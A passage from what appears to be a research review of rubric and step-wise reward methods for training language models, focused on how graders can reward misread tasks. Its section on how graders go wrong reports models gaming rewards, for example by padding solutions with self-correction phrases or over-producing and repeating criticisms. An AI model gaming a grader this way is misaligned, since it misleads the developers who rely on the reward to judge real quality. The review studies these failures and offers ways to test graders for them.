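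Understanding of the task is one of the five aspects in the quality score, but a misread plan can still earn a high reward. If it loses only the marks for understanding, q is 0.8. If the two readings also have the same answer and the plan raises the executor's success rate from 0.5 to 1, the reward is 0.70, compared with 0.75 for an equally helpful faithful plan with full marks. On a very hard task with an easy misreading, the misread plan could earn 0.90 while faithful plans fail and earn nothing. The executor sees the original task, so it may sometimes correct a misread plan, but the reported results measure accuracy, not how often this happens.

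*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, ReMUL, which rewards reasoning from which several other models can derive consistent answers. The paper's own method shuffles the steps of a trace and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Correct answers earn more reward the more they depend on the order of the steps. On five unseen kinds of puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way reached 46.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.8 per cent when trained with outcome rewards alone. But an answer reached by carefully solving the wrong problem also depends on the order of the steps, so this reward has no particular tendency to reject misreadings.

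### Crediting steps, reference solutions and fatal errors

A single rubric score for a whole solution rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step in about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the 388 solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. Their method therefore links each rubric item to a step and adjusts the reward for that step alone. It averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 69.0 for whole-solution rubrics and 67.3 for outcome rewards under the same training settings.

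The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of the step-wise method's 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 for whole-solution rubrics. Correct answers with a wrong step fell from two to none.

This method can miss misreadings for two reasons. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing solutions with correct answers to solutions with wrong ones, so any solution that reached a correct answer by misreading the task was among the examples to imitate. The method also compares each step across rollouts, so a mistake that appears in every rollout produces no signal.

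Giving the grader a full reference solution may help it detect that an attempt solved a different problem. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about images, using correct answers with flawed reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter grader rejected 46 per cent of them with no reference, 50 per cent with the final answer and 82 per cent with a full solution. The last figure is probably too high, because the team chose the test cases from attempts that this grader had already rejected with the full solution. In training, replacing the full solutions with final answers lowered average benchmark accuracy from 66.7 to 64.7 per cent, which is better evidence that full solutions help. In their example of a flawed success, the model understood the question but misperceived the picture, overlooking one horse and inventing another, and still counted four.

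One recent reward explicitly penalises a misreading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) grades each segment of a forecaster's work with a rubric, but gives −1 for any fatal error, whatever the rubric score. One fatal error is "target time drift", which appears to mean forecasting for a different date from the one in the question. This penalty is much stricter than deducting one point in ten. It also covers invented facts and leaked outcomes, so fewer penalties alone would not show that the model had learned to read dates more carefully.

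### How graders go wrong

Graders can reward the appearance of careful work. In Xie and colleagues' study, the model averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per solution after training with whole-solution rubrics, up from 0.9 before. It looped in 48.1 per cent of its solutions, compared with 26.5 per cent under the step-wise method. But the untrained model had looped in 56.8 per cent, so the phrases are a clearer sign of gaming than the loops.

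*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to write critiques. When the reward depended on how many human criticisms it matched, the model produced far too many criticisms. When the reward also penalised irrelevant criticisms, the model eventually repeated itself, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Limiting the rubric's influence can help: in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), accuracy peaked at a rubric weight of 0.5 and declined above it.

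Partial credit can also reward misreadings. *PhysElite* (2026), an olympiad physics benchmark, gives half marks for a step that has the right idea but lacks a condition. If later steps follow correctly from that one, a solution to the wrong problem can lose very few marks. Human examiners also have to decide how to mark work that carries an earlier error forward. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that AI graders sometimes applied the rules for such work differently from the examiners, and sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking answer after seriously flawed reasoning.

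Researchers can test whether a grader checks the solution against the question. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) proposes that a step grader's score should stay the same when a solution is reworded and drop when the solution is paired with the wrong question. An unrelated question is easy to spot, so a harder test would use two questions that differ in one condition but have the same answer, such as the Saturday project with and without the condition that excludes the first day.

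A stricter grader can also enforce one reading of an ambiguous task. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to compare two responses, rewarding the models only when both their verdict and their reasons match people's. This raised agreement with human reasons from 25 to 37 per cent. In one example, a user asks for advertisements with a "count limit 100". o3-mini chose the better response but never checked its length, while o3 checked and found that the other response exceeded the 100-character limit.

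However, the request does not say what to count. The rejected response contains about 65 words, so it meets a 100-word limit, and the paper itself calls the limit a word count at one point. A judge that counted words would get no credit for this item, although its reading is reasonable.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, settles such disputes by going back to the text of the question. One question asked for logarithmic derivatives "with respect to N", which could mean N or log N. The graders accepted either reading, as long as the answer stated its convention and used it consistently. They also rejected a correct formula that lacked the derivation the question had asked for. This is practical for a benchmark because people settle each dispute once and apply the decision to every model. In a training run the grader scores attempts automatically, so the rubric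 has to list the acceptable readings before training starts.
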